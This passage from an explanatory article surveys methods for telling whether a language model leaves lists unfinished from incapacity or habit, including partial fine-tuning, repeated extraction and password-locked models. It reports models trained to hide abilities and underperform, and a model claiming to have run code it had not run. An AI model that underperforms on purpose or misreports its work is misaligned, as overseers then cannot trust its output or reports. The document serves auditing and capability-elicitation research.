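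Their own method, limited-parameter fine-tuning, does not require the tester to know what triggers the habit. The researchers trained both models on 450 openly unfinished answers, without any mention of oversight, and updated only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the habit in one situation should need less change to show it everywhere. They measured this with a score based on the number of requested items, N, and completed items, K:

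score = min(100, 250 × (N − K) / N)

A model that completes six of ten items gets the full score of 100, and one that completes nine gets 25.

The model with the hidden habit of leaving lists unfinished learned to do so faster than the control did. The difference was clearest when the researchers updated 10 to 50% of the parameters, compared with 3 to 10% for most of the other habits they tested, such as flattering the user's faulty reasoning. In another comparison, where they updated 5%, all five of their specially trained models struggled to learn to leave lists unfinished, including the one that already had the habit. They suspect this is because the behaviour involves a list of items, while the others involve ordinary prose.

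Too much training hides the difference, because any model can learn to stop early from enough examples, and with too little training neither model learns anything. The tester therefore has to try several fractions and compare the results with a suitable control. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method gives false alarms or misses a habit, or test it on a model that had learned to stop early in ordinary training.

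They did test two other habits that they had not trained into the models. Gemma3-27b-it tends to express apparent distress in long conversations. Updating 15 to 25% of its parameters brought this out as strongly as full training did, but updating the same share was not enough in two similar-sized models without the habit. The other habit, found in an earlier search, was that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes reported running code that it had not run. Updating 5% of its parameters produced 64% of the level of this behaviour that full training did, compared with 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had not found. The method may therefore also work for natural habits of leaving work unfinished, if someone can find a comparable model without the habit.

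All this measures a model's tendency to leave lists unfinished. To find out whether the model could complete those lists, the tester would have to train it on complete answers.

### Repeated attempts and a skeleton

EVE (extraction, validation and enumeration), a method Chen and Fleming published in February 2026, takes some decisions about completeness away from the model. They tested it on 100 patents, asking four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to list every sensor and actuator (a part that acts on the physical world, such as a motor).

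In the extraction stage, a model answers up to four separate prompts for the complete list, and a program merges the answers. In the validation stage, a model answers further prompts about whether each candidate is correct and whether it is another name for something already on the list. A majority vote determines which candidates to keep.

| Stage | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 0.656 | 0.573 | 0.563 |
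| Two lists merged | 0.878 | 0.331 | 0.457 |
| Three lists merged | 0.907 | 0.225 | 0.348 |
| Four lists merged | 0.921 | 0.169 | 0.278 |
| Four lists merged, then validated | 0.814 | 0.738 | 0.735 |

The second attempt found most of the missing parts. If every part had the same independent 65.6% chance of being in each list, two lists together would contain 88.2% of the parts, almost exactly the measured figure. Four lists would contain 98.6%, but they reached only 92.1%. Most omissions therefore varied between attempts, while a smaller group of parts was missing from nearly all of them. The prompts also differed, for example by asking about interfaces or control loops, so some of the improvement may come from the new wording rather than from repetition.

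Merging four lists also added so many wrong and duplicate entries that only about one entry in six was correct. Duplicates were a particular problem because a patent can call the same device a "front radar" in one place and an "obstacle detection sensor" in another. Validation removed most of these entries but also some correct ones, lowering recall from 92.1% to 81.4%. The headline gains over a single list of 24% in recall, 29% in precision and 31% in F1 are relative, and each equals about 16 or 17 percentage points.

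For the last stage, the models had to describe every way a combination of parts could behave unsafely. When they listed these cases freely, they gave an average of 4.0 per patent. EVE instead uses a program to go through every combination of sensor, controller, actuator and type of failure, and prompts the model to describe each one. This raised the average to 110.8 cases per patent.

The free lists look more like a selection than a failed attempt at completeness, since all four models averaged between 3.8 and 4.2 cases. The safety method recognises four basic types of unsafe action, so the models may have given one example of each. The program generated the cases in the much longer skeleton lists, so their number doesn't measure the models' own ability to list cases. It doesn't measure recall either, because any wrongly identified sensor adds a whole set of cases that do not exist, and Chen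 and Fleming did not check the lists against a complete answer.

EVE is therefore more useful for completing lists than for explaining why models skip items. The repeated attempts come closest to a diagnostic test. They suggest that a fixed inability to recognise the parts caused only a minority of the misses, but they do not show whether the rest came from noise in the model's processing or from a habit of listing the most obvious parts and stopping.

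### Fine-tuning on complete lists

Light fine-tuning can show whether a model already has an ability that it does not normally use. If training on a few complete lists is enough to make it complete new ones, it probably learned to apply an existing ability rather than learning the whole skill from those examples.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested this with abilities they had hidden themselves. They trained models to answer well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter contains much less information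 than a complete answer.

The recovered ability also carried over to kinds of problems that were not in the examples. In a test of list completion, if training on complete lists of refund requests also makes a model finish lists of overdue invoices, the examples cannot have taught it which invoices to list. They must have changed something more general, such as how it responds to a request for every item.

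*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a model's original performance and its performance after full fine-tuning. Training thousands or tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny share of a model with billions, closed 95% of the gap.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model learns from its examples. The loss on an example is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions, so a surprising answer has a high loss. Excess description length, or EDL, compares the losses during training with the loss on new examples afterwards:

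EDL = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) − n × final loss on new examples

Each training loss is the loss on an example just before the model learns from it. Suppose a model has a loss of 40 bits on its first complete list and 8 bits on each of the next nine, and its final loss on new lists is also 8 bits. Its EDL is 112 − 80 = 32 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily from 40 to 8 bits over 1,000 lists, the EDL is about 16,000 bits. Both models reach the same final loss, but the second absorbed about 500 times as much information.

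In experiments on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, *Bits That Count* found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Likewise, a model that can already write either a full list or a representative selection may need only one example to learn which the user wants.

Quick improvement can still mislead because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, models often learn the format of an answer quickly and the actual task slowly. For lists, the format could simply be more lines, so a model might recover some missing refund requests by including more messages of every kind. The tester therefore has to check precision as well as recall. A useful control would be to train a second copy of the model on equally long lists of randomly chosen messages. If its recall improves as much, the original examples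 taught the model only to write longer lists.

Slow improvement doesn't prove a limit either. Greenblatt and colleagues could not fully recover hidden abilities, however many examples they used, when the examples were often wrong or hard for the model to imitate. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues note in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that people have brought out previously unknown abilities in some models long after release. A failed attempt shows only that those examples and that training method did not work.

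### An order of tests with only an API

Someone with only API access can start with the tests that change the least, and should use lists for which a program can produce every correct item. The sampling and effort settings should stay the same throughout.

1. Check whether the answer reached the maximum output length. If it did, raise the limit before testing anything else.
2. Calculate recall and precision, and mark the position of every miss. Gaps throughout the list and a missing tail need different follow-up tests.
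3. Ask about each missed item separately. If the model also misjudges it alone, the problem is the item and not the list.
4. Repeat the original request five to ten times, to see whether the same items are missing.
5. Put the list in a new order several times and see whether the misses follow the items or stay in the same positions.
6. Ask for every item in plain words, without asking for a longer answer or written checks, and compare the number of reasoning tokens.
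7. Give the model its unfinished answer and ask it to continue from the next item.
8. Only then try required slots, shorter lists and higher effort, mainly to find a procedure that works.

The sixth and seventh steps provide most of the evidence about policy. If the model finds the missing items when the request changes, with no more reasoning than before, it was doing less than it could. If it finds them only when given its own unfinished answer, it had stopped too early, which could be due to either a preference for short answers or a lack of long examples. If it instead repeats or invents items after item 88, that would point to a capability limit.

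Some providers offer fine-tuning through an API, so a tester can train a model on complete lists without access to its weights. Kane and colleagues suggest that providers could extend these services to let auditors update only a fraction of the parameters.

A tester with access to the weights can check the token probabilities at the point where the model stops. After entry 88 in the translation example, the stop token may have a probability of 60% and the correct start of entry 89 a probability of 35%. In that case the model could probably have produced the next entry, and blocking the stop token should let it continue. If entry 89 is no more probable than entries the model has already translated, the model has probably lost track of which entry comes next. A tester could also record the output of the attention heads that control stopping in the middle of another list and insert it at the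 stopping point, as Gandikota and colleagues did with an image model, to see whether the model finishes the list.

Even with access to a model's internals, researchers may not be able to tell where a stopping habit came from. The most direct test is to run the same lists on versions of the model saved before and after each stage of post-training, but usually only the developer has those versions.
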